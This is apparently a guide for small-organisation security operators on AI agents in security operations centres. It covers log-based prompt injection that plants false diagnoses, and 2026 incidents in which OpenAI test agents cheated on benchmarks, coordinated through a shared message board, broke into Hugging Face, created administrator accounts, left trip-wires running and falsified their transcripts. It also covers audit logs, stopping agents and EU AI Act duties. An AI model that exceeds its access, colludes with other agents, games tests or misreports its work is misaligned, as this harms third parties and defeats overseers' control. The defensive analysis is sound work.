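Suppose an attacker sends faulty requests to a small firm's website, causing hundreds of errors. The requests also contain a false technical explanation for the errors. When the errors trigger an alert, the AI searches the logs, finds the explanation and adopts it as its diagnosis. It then recommends a repair based on that diagnosis, such as going back to an older version of a program. The older version has a known flaw, which the attacker uses to break in.

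The operator sees a real alert, a coherent explanation and what looks like routine maintenance. The planted text gave the AI an easy way to finish its task, so it didn't need to contain an instruction to abandon it. In a SOC, the false explanation might instead be that an attack is an authorised test, which would lead the AI to close the alert.

### The experiments on IT operations

The main evidence comes from *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues; preprint August 2025, USENIX Security conference 2026). AIOps is the use of AI to find and repair faults in IT systems.

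The researchers attacked three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system. They combined two agent designs with two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and tried to get the agents to make three harmful repairs: adding an untrusted software source, installing a vulnerable version and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The simulated attacker could use only the public parts of each application and knew nothing about the agent.

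The agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials, and in 82% even with the most resistant combination, which used GPT-4.1. Ten standard prompt injections all failed, even against the most vulnerable setup, and the agent recognised over half of them as malicious. A product that resists standard prompt injections may therefore still accept a false diagnosis.

The applications had no real faults, so the agent had no true explanation to compare with the attacker's. On a system with a real fault, it might have found better evidence. The researchers also counted an attack as successful when the agent arrived at the harmful repair, and no human approvers took part.

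However, approvers may struggle, because the agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the web server, which the planted text had not mentioned. An operator who checked the version number would find it correct.

Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work on AI in SOCs too, but did not test it there.

### Security tasks and newer models

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on SOC tasks using artificial logs. Each test used 120 malicious entries containing planted text. Some of this text falsely claimed to come from the security team, and some imitated the formatting that marks the end of a log and the start of a verdict.

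| Defence | False authority: attack labelled harmless | Forged formatting: misleading summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Outsiders' text marked as untrusted | 15% | 75% |
| Marked, with suspicious phrases removed | 22% | 27% |
| Marked, with answers limited to set options | 33% | 38% |

Most of the misleading summaries omitted the attack or played it down without calling it harmless. This is a particular problem for a non-expert, who is likely to rely on the summary.

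Across all tasks and types of attack, the average success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with limited answers. But two of the four types hardly worked even without defences. For the other two, shown in the table, the average fell from about 51% to 24%. These figures come from one small, older model, so they are a better guide to which defences help than to how often a current product would fail.

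Newer models differ widely in how often they run commands planted in logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as assistants that investigate and fix cloud systems, with 160 trials each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, while Llama 3.3 70B ran it in 86% of trials. When Shah told the models to report their findings without fixing anything, Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials, but the other seven did so in fewer than 2%. The study measured only whether the models ran the command, so their reports may still have been misleading.

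Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 72% of trials, yet it ran other dangerous commands in 19%. It ran none on harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on poisoned ones, so it is a problem even without an attacker.

*AgentShield* (2026) reports lower success rates, with planted instructions working at most 10% of the time against modern models with no added defence. Much of the difference probably comes from which models were tested and how the planted text was disguised. An operator buying a SOC product may not know which model it uses or when the vendor changes it.

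### From demonstrations to real attacks

In August 2026, the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack it calls Ghostjacking on agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. In the Cloudflare case, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, the firewall blocks a malicious request and records it word for word. An analyst then asks the AI to review the blocked requests, and the AI mistakes the planted text for a real finding.

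The agent then changed settings that control where a company's web and email traffic goes. *The firewall blocked the attack* (Churchill, 2026) reports that one leading coding agent followed the planted text in nine out of ten attempts, and that Tenet found 48 organisations with the same vulnerable setup. These organisations were exposed, but the finding does not show that anyone had attacked them. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) notes that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests.

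Real attackers have started trying to deceive security AI through files and emails. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware containing 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. The researchers link the malware to North Korea. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text, including a whole romance novel, to get past AI filters. Sublime Security found the emails, and one of its engineers said, "We did not see it work".

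There appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker deceiving the AI in a working SOC through the logs it reads. This is weak reassurance, because a successful attack may leave only an alert marked "resolved".

It may be easier to make an AI stop an investigation than to make it report something false. Help Net Security reports that the company Tracebit defended a test network by planting text that triggered the safety rules of the AI agents attacking it. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, gained full administrator access in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it. A SOC agent might respond differently, since it isn't attacking anything. Still, SOC software should treat a refusal as an unfinished investigation and keep the alert open.

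### Why approval adds so little

An attack through the logs is the hardest AI-caused event for a non-expert to handle. When an AI wrongly isolates a bookkeeper's laptop, the bookkeeper's complaint gives the operator evidence from outside the AI. But if text planted in the logs misleads the AI, the explanation and the recommended action both come from the misled AI, and the attacker may have triggered the alert too. The alert, explanation and recommendation all agree, which makes the case look stronger than it is.

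Requiring approval before the AI acts gives the operator a chance to refuse but no new reason to refuse. Screenshots may not help either, because the log entry they show is genuine, even though the attacker wrote part of it.

An operator with little expertise can still look for log entries that contain repair advice or claims that an activity is safe. Such entries are suspicious because a log normally records what happened. Some genuine error messages also contain repair advice, so the operator should confirm it with the software's supplier before following it.

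### Marking or removing outsiders' text

Marking text as untrusted takes little effort. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, it helped a lot against false claims of authority but much less against forged formatting. Filters that look for suspicious wording are also unreliable. In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts outside a log.

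Removing the text is more effective. Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, which sends a harmless marker through an application's public inputs to find where those inputs appear in the logs. It then replaces outsiders' text in those places with a label such as "User#12" before the agent reads it. When the researchers repeated their experiment with AIOpsShield, it blocked every attack without making the agents noticeably worse at finding faults.

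AIOpsShield can miss an input that nobody found during setup, or a log with no regular structure. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who reaches the AI another way, such as through a malicious tool. Someone has to repeat the setup when the application changes.

Pasquini and colleagues could discard text written by outsiders because it is rarely needed to find a fault, but in a SOC that text is often the evidence of the attack. A web request, for example, may be recognisable as malicious only from its wording. The SOC can keep the original text for analysts and check it with ordinary detection rules, then pass the AI only the label and the rules' results. This won't work for phishing triage, where the AI's job is to read the email.

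### Restricting the remedies

A read-only agent can't make a harmful repair, whatever it reads. Shah suggests that if the AI has to act, separate software should allow searches automatically, send changes to a person, and block free-form commands and changes to permissions. These rules would have stopped most of the attacks in his test even when nobody detected the planted text.

The drawback is that an expert has to write and maintain the rules, and the AI can't carry out an unusual repair even when it is right. A list of permitted actions also doesn't stop the AI from misusing one, for example by isolating the wrong laptop or closing a real alert.

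Closing an alert therefore needs its own restriction. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the AI cite the log fields that support any verdict that an alert is harmless. Software could then keep the alert open if an outsider could have written all the cited fields. More alerts would reach people, but the operator wouldn't have to recognise the planted text.

### Checking with a source the attacker can't write to

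Independent confirmation is the most useful defence for a non-expert because it provides a second source they would otherwise lack. That source has to get its information by a different route. A second security tool that copied the same web request isn't independent, even if the request appears on several dashboards.

| The AI's claim | Poor check | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| The website needs an older version of a program. | Another log of the same requests | The supplier's advice, from a web address the operator already has |
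| The sign-ins were an authorised test. | A note in the ticket | A phone call to the person who would have authorised it |
| The overnight transfer was a backup. | The name of the file in the alert | The backup system's own schedule and history |

These checks work only if the attacker cannot access the systems they rely on. An attacker who controls the backup system can alter its history, and one who has taken over a manager's email account can answer an emailed question. A phone call to a known number is safer than email.

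Software can do part of the checking. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing the events a system sent with those that arrived, and checking whether one source accounts for most of the evidence. If nearly all the errors behind a diagnosis come from one outside address, the operator can ask an expert to repeat the investigation with those errors excluded. An attacker can evade the single-source check by using many addresses.

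Confirmation takes time, and nobody may answer the phone at 4 a.m. An operator shouldn't wait for confirmation before isolating a laptop when the isolation is easy to undo. Waiting makes more sense before installing software, weakening a security setting or closing a serious alert, provided the organisation has listed the sources and phone numbers in advance.

### Asking a second model

A second AI model can review the first one's conclusion at any hour, though this takes extra computing and adds some delay. The same text may fool both models, however. If an attack fools each model 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, it fools both 4% of the time. If the same wording tends to fool both, the figure stays near 20%.

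Using a different model as the reviewer should help, given how much Shah's results varied. It is also better to show the reviewer only the proposed action and facts from protected sources, not the untrusted text. The reviewer could then judge whether the action is dangerous, but it would know too little to say whether the diagnosis is right. If it reads the first model's explanation instead of the untrusted text, the attacker's argument may still reach it, made more convincing by true details the first model added.

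### Finding out afterwards

Decoys can reveal that an AI has been deceived. *AgentShield* gives the AI fake tools and passwords that it has no legitimate reason to use, so using one raises an alarm. On commercial models, the decoys caught at least 90.7% of the attacks that succeeded. They raised no false alarms in 485 tests of normal use on one of those models. However, someone has to set up the decoys, and an AI tricked only into closing an alert may never touch one.

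Good records help an expert find where the investigation went wrong. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that split diagnosis into four logged stages, so that investigators could identify the faulty stage and rerun the work from there. For an attack through telemetry, the audit log must also include the original text of every entry the AI read, so that the operator can give an expert the evidence instead of the deceived AI's account of it.

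## AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026 and the records they left

The AI agents in this section were experimental or general-purpose agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic, not SOC products. In 2026 they got into systems they had no permission to use. A SOC agent has a narrower job, but if it exceeds its authority, someone still has to notice, stop it and work out what it did.

The best-documented case is the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published accounts of it. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, led the investigation.

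### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the agents in isolated environments with some of its products' safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages.

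Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Most of these agents used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI says a model's tendency to attack other systems can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. Although this figure comes from the company's own early experiments, a SOC agent with ordinary safeguards is probably much less likely to behave like this. But it may already have permission to disable accounts, so it has fewer barriers to doing harm.

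### Warnings that nobody connected

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

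A week later, the agents overloaded the software store and it went down. This time responders found that agents had given themselves administrator access to it. OpenAI took the store offline, saved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. The company believed this had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

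OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board in early July, although staff had come across it in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The monitoring tools had worked, at least in part, but people dealt with a network scan and then a crashed service, and nobody with the authority to stop the tests saw that the same agents had caused both.

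A non-expert operator can guard against this by keeping a one-line record of every incident involving the AI. If the same agent appears a second time, the operator sends both incidents to an expert, even if each has already been explained. The Decoder reports that METR has similarly called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to outside investigators.

### Who noticed, and how late

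Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity in the research systems. The activity came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI itself. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI announced its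 role the following day in a statement that it updated as the investigation continued (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI found out about its agents' attack on Hugging Face nine days after they first broke in, through an alert about something else and a conversation with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's records showed what the intruder had done but not who it was. OpenAI's records could identify the agents, but nobody had yet searched those records for the attack.

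Two other incidents took longer to become known. In one, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The other was a group of breaches that Anthropic disclosed.

| Event | When it happened | When the AI company knew | When it told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
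| Access to the Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September |
| Breaches disclosed by Anthropic | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

OpenAI learned of the Medicare access at least a month after it happened and reported it at least ten weeks after. Anthropic disclosed the earliest of its breaches at least three months after it happened, though the company may have known about it for some of that time.

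These delays affect how long an organisation needs to keep its logs. A SOC that deletes logs after 30 days would have lost every June entry before August began. Keeping them for a year would have covered all three events.

### What AI did for Hugging Face's defenders

Hugging Face used AI much as a SOC does. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model triages the company's security telemetry, and connections between the signals the model picked out revealed the attack.

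Hugging Face then gave AI agents a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The agents rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but it doesn't report how many mistakes the agents made. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a later count of 17,600 actions over four and a half days. A person who spent ten seconds on each action would need about 49 hours to review them all.

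Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models running on their providers' computers, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack commands in the log because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that defenders shouldn't assume their tools will work on material from a real attack. A small organisation probably can't run a large model itself, but it can ask its SOC provider to run the AI on the log of an old attack and show that it produces an answer.

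AI detection also depends on someone being available to respond. The attackers spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

The defenders' logs were less useful for explaining why the attack happened. In the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company infers that the agent was trying to cheat on its test and thought Hugging Face might host the solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, conclude that most wanted to learn how the test was scored. An operator who has to restore a service can usually leave the question of motive until later.

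### What an audit log must hold

The investigations show which details people need when they reconstruct an agent's actions. Suppose a SOC agent disables the bookkeeper's account. A useful log entry might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Triage agent 7, which has its own account | Which agent did this? |
| Instruction | "Investigate alert 4412", sent by the alert queue | Who or what asked for it? |
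| Material read | 40 sign-in records and one email, with their original text | What could have influenced it? |
| Tool call and result | Disable account; the directory reported success | What did it do? |
| Approval | None; the SOC's rules allow this action without one | Which person agreed? |
| State before and after | Enabled, then disabled; group memberships unchanged | What does undo have to restore? |
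| Time | 09:14:07 UTC | What happened first? |

Each agent needs its own identity because a shared one hides which agent acted. OpenAI had given many of its test runs the same credential for the software store. The agents made up names for themselves on the message board, but these were a poor substitute, and Wijk and colleagues at first mistook one for a phase of a project. Separate identities also allow one agent to be blocked without stopping the rest. According to noze, a shared credential at Hugging Face carried full administrator rights over a group of servers.

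The log should record the source of each instruction as well as its text. OpenAI's agents started with a task from OpenAI, but once they reached the message board, they took assignments from other agents. An investigator who saw only the original task would not know why an agent working on a software puzzle was attacking another company.

The log needs to name the person who gave each approval, for a similar reason. One agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless description. When Wijk and colleagues asked an AI to review this, it suggested that the behaviour might be less worrying because other agents had approved the change. A reviewer could make the same mistake if the log records only that a change was approved, and not who approved it.

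A record of the system's state before and after an agent's change makes it possible to undo that change. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected group of servers from scratch. Without a reliable record of what an agent changed, a full rebuild may be the only safe option, and a small office could lose days of work while it happens.

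The order of events is hard to reconstruct when records lack exact times or use different time zones. The transcripts that OpenAI gave the outside researchers had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers had to estimate those, and checked their estimates against exact times for 20 actions. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the agents at 17:37 UTC. If the responders had recorded California time, their entry would read 10:37, and they would appear to have acted before the alert.

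### Why the agent's own account is not enough

OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their work because they believed an automated scorer would read it. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found false entries in about 7% of them, where the transcript showed one command but the agent had run another. The falsifications they found were all small, obvious tests, but they note that more skilful ones would be harder to find.

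OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitoring systems receive. The two findings seem to conflict, but both could be right, because a log can accurately record a tool's output even when that output is false. The researchers also note that the steps an agent took to prepare its falsification stayed visible in the transcript.

Locking a log protects entries after they are written but doesn't ensure they are true. To check them, the SOC needs a second record from the system on which the agent acted. If the agent reports that it isolated a laptop, the network equipment should show the laptop's traffic stopping. If it reports that it only read an account, the directory's log should show no change to that account.

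Wijk and colleagues used this idea to test whether their records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the agents' transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' environments reset, which wiped recent entries.

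A non-expert can run a smaller version of this check. Once a month, the operator picks ten account changes attributed to the AI in the directory's log and looks for each in the AI's audit log. The operator sends any entry that appears in only one log to an expert. The check needs care with Defender, because its changes may appear under a system account.

An AI's summary of the log isn't independent evidence. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and found that it often sided with the agent it was investigating. One AI reviewer missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers saw no sign that the AI had deliberately misled them, but they couldn't rule it out.

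### Keeping the log out of reach

An agent that can change its own log can hide its mistakes, intentionally or not. Denying it permission to edit or delete entries isn't enough if it can gain administrator access. By 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems had obtained credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. Wijk and colleagues studied a copy of the message board dated 20 July. They think it unlikely that agents had altered the copy, but couldn't rule it out.

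A safer arrangement places separate software between the agent and its tools. This software logs each action as it happens and immediately sends the entry to storage that a different administrator controls. The storage allows new entries but blocks changes to existing ones until a set date. Neither the agent nor the account that manages it can sign in to the storage. A small organisation could use another provider's storage, as long as the operator can read the log when the main SOC console is down.

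The storage should also raise an alarm if entries stop arriving. An agent or an attacker may find it easier to cut off the log than to falsify it, and the resulting gap looks much like a period when little happened.

### What a full log costs

Storage is the smallest cost of keeping a log. An agent that handles 100 alerts a day and logs two megabytes of text for each would produce 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

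One alert's full record, at two megabytes, contains more than 300,000 words and would take a person about 22 hours to read. AI can help, but it can be expensive. In six days, Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free. They then struggled to check the more than a thousand pages of analysis their AI produced. An ordinary SOC incident would be far smaller, but operators still shouldn't be expected to read the raw log.

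The privacy risk is harder to reduce. A log of everything the agent reads will contain staff emails, sign-in locations and sometimes passwords. In a clinic, it could also contain patients' names. An attacker who got into the log could find all of this in one place.

The SOC can limit the damage by removing passwords before storage and encrypting the original text so that only named investigators can read it. It can also keep the full text for less time than the short record of actions, but it must keep it long enough for someone to notice a problem, which took at least a month in the Medicare case. Alternatively, it can store a link to each record in the SIEM instead of a second copy. This saves space and exposes less, but the link becomes useless if the SIEM deletes the record first.

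### From the full log to one page

OpenAI's report ends with a seven-page timeline written for specialists. An operator needs something shorter, and ordinary software can do most of the work of producing it without AI. It can drop the searches and keep the actions that changed something, used a new credential or reached a new system. It can also combine repeated actions into one line, put every time on the same clock and replace account codes with names. Each line should link to the original entries so that an expert can check it.

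For 19 July, when the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, the result might look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring tool | Raised an alert about unusual account activity |
| 14:43 | Agents | Stole login tokens and read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents | Took full control of a server |
| 16:48 | An agent | Created an administrator account |
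| 17:11 | Not recorded | Deleted workloads that agents had created |
| 17:37 | Responders | Began stopping the test runs |
| 00:55, 20 July | Responders | Deleted the administrator account |

Someone with no security training can see that five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the agents, and that the agents took over a server in that time. They can also see that OpenAI didn't name who did the deleting at 17:11 in its published timeline. The operator doesn't need to know who it was but does need to ask, because the deletion was routine cleanup if a responder did it and may have destroyed evidence if an agent did.

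A language model can put the entries into plain words, but it shouldn't choose which ones to include, because it may leave out important ones, as the AI did in Google's study of incident summaries. An expert can set the selection rules in advance, and the software should print "not recorded" wherever a field is empty.

### How to stop an agent

Closing a chat window may not stop the agent, because the window only displays what a program elsewhere is doing. The agent may keep running on the vendor's servers, restart on a schedule or have handed work to other agents. Typing "stop" is only a request, which the agent may not follow.

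An agent can also leave behind programs that keep running after it stops. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that set up automatic "trip-wires" to send information back after their runs had ended. At Hugging Face, agents left a program on the company's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds.

A more reliable way to stop an agent is to take away what it needs:

1. **Revoke its credentials.** Disable the agent's account, end its open sessions and cancel its keys. Do the same for any account it created.
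2. **Cut its network access.** Block the agent's connections to the organisation's systems and to the internet, but leave its machine switched on.
3. **Halt scheduled runs.** Turn off timed jobs, automatic restarts and any other agents it started.
4. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the logs, the agent's instructions and settings, and any files it made before anyone deletes, restarts or reinstalls anything.

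The first step is to revoke the agent's credentials, because they let it act from anywhere, but the operator can miss some. On 19 July, agents using a different model regained administrator access to OpenAI's software store with secrets that earlier agents had left there. The operator therefore has to cut network access too, even if they think they have revoked every credential.

Preserving evidence comes last in the list only because the agent may still be doing harm, but it has to happen before the clean-up. Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with an outside service connected OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI kept copies of the files when it arranged their removal. Deleting them without keeping copies would have destroyed that evidence. A non-expert can help by photographing the screen and noting who did what and when. They should also ask the vendor to keep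 its own records and to say which version of the model was running.

The operator then has to confirm that the agent has stopped, by looking in the systems' own logs for any new activity under the agent's identity, including after the time of its next scheduled run. OpenAI had reports by 23 July that everything using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

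Someone also needs permission to do all this without having to persuade others first. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had the right evidence but decided to let the run continue. The company now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on software to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, though it designed that monitoring knowing what had happened.

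The 30-minute rule suits a non-expert because they don't have to prove that the agent has done something wrong. But in a SOC, the AI will sometimes stop when nothing is wrong, and alerts will pile up while it is off. The ordinary detection rules should keep running during a stop, and the provider should agree beforehand who will read the alerts.

If the agent has only made a bad judgement, detect-only mode may be enough, and the SOC keeps its coverage. An agent that has exceeded its authority should also lose its access to data. In either case, the setting has to remove the agent's permissions, because an instruction not to use them leaves the decision to the agent.

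Before the investigation is complete, the operator should tell anyone whose systems the agent may have reached. This is separate from any legal deadline for reporting. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face when it called about the credentials, and it learned of the attack from that call.

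## What European law and official guidance require of the operator

The EU's AI Act requires a competent human overseer for some AI systems, but probably not for most SOC tools. A small organisation's firmest duties come from data protection law. Larger organisations in certain sectors must also report serious incidents under the NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A firm that switches on an AI security product is usually the deployer.

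### What the overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14, the provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the overseer must be able to do, shown here with possible SOC equivalents:

| Article 14 | In a SOC |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and spot anomalies | Know which computers the AI can't see, and notice if it suddenly closes twice as many alerts |
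| Stay aware of automation bias | Check a sample of closed alerts |
| Interpret the output correctly | Recognise that "no results" describes one search |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Reopen an alert or release a laptop |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Switch the AI to detect-only mode |

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. It requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera, where two people must confirm a result unless an exception applies. Other systems could comply if the AI acts first and a person reviews the action afterwards, provided that person can reverse it in practice.

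Stopping a SOC's AI doesn't release the computers it has already isolated, so a sensible "safe state" would also include giving the operator a list of containments still in force. The Act doesn't go into that detail.

### How long to keep the logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so a provider could arguably comply without storing the original text that an investigator needs to find a prompt injection.

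The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would have been long enough for the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which all came to light within four months.

However, the duty to keep logs covers only those under the deployer's control. A customer whose managed provider holds all the logs may have none to keep, so the contract should give the customer a copy of them or the right to request one.

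### What counts as competence

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The Act doesn't define competence.

It could mean knowing what the AI system does, where it fails and how to stop it. An office manager could learn that fairly quickly. It could also mean being able to judge the AI's conclusions, which takes security training when a conclusion concerns a command line.

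The second reading fits Article 14 better, because an overseer who can't interpret a verdict can only guess whether to override it. But Article 14 also says oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context. An AI that only drafts reports should therefore need a less skilled overseer than one that disables accounts.

There is no agreed test for whether oversight is effective, or for whether an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define either standard.

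Authority is easier to check. An operator who needs a director's approval to stop the AI lacks that authority, however well trained they are. Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must then inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

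Small organisations may not realise that these duties would be theirs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by an adviser who helps deployers prepare for the Act, describes a common belief that Article 26 is "the vendor's job".

### Why most SOC tools fall outside

An AI system can count as high-risk by falling under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. One entry covers safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That entry doesn't include healthcare, so a clinic's SOC wouldn't qualify under it.

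Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act, narrows the entry further. As Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. A tool that looks for stolen passwords protects people from physical harm indirectly at most, unlike a water-pressure sensor, which does so directly.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this exclusion to tools that detect unauthorised access or suspicious email addresses. They also exclude an AI honeypot, a decoy system that finds and neutralises threats in real time. The honeypot example suggests that acting on a detected threat doesn't by itself make a security tool high-risk.

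Under the draft, the organisation using the system must also be one that a member state has formally identified as critical. The same product could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out.

The word "solely" leaves some cases unclear. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* excludes AI that watches an energy grid's networks for intrusions and alerts staff, but the AI in that example works independently of the systems that control the grid. The same page includes AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdown procedures. Neither example covers a product that does both jobs, or one that can disconnect a water pump's controller to contain an attack.

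### How a SOC tool could still be high-risk

Annex I of the Act lists product safety laws, including those for medical devices, lifts and machinery. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under one of these laws and the product needs an independent safety assessment.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the recital's cybersecurity exclusion applies only to critical infrastructure. A cybersecurity component of a regulated product could therefore count as a safety component if its failure endangered people or property. The draft counts false positives and false negatives as possible failures.

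Suppose a manufacturer builds an AI into an infusion pump to detect attacks, and the AI can disconnect the pump from the system that sends its dosing instructions. A false positive might interrupt a patient's treatment. The case for classifying this AI as high-risk is much stronger than for a general SOC tool that protects office laptops. The draft also covers add-ons and remote services, so selling the AI separately from the pump wouldn't necessarily avoid the rules.

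*High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) also notes that cybersecurity AI could fall within this route. But the draft guidelines quote the definition of "safety component" from before the Act's 2026 amendment. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI the key amendments to the AI Act* advises providers to check their classifications against the new definition.

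A SOC tool might also count as high-risk because it monitors staff. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace* explains that AI intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance can be high-risk. A tool that scores employees on how likely they are to steal data comes much closer to this category than one that checks whether someone has hijacked the bookkeeper's account, because the first evaluates the employees and the second mainly evaluates the account. An employer must tell the affected staff before using a high-risk system at work.

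Some Annex III systems can be exempt from the high-risk category if they do only minor or preparatory work. Under the Commission's draft, systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or behaviour, can't be exempt. Adding a human approver doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category either, according to Bollard and colleagues.

Classification depends mainly on the product's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in advertising as well as contracts. An operator can therefore start by reading the sales page. If the page promotes the product for monitoring staff as well as detecting attacks, the operator should ask the vendor in writing how it classified the product and why.

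The vendor's answer may change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Even so, the exclusion for ordinary SOC tools is fairly secure, because the recital and the Commission's examples both support it.

### What changed in 2026

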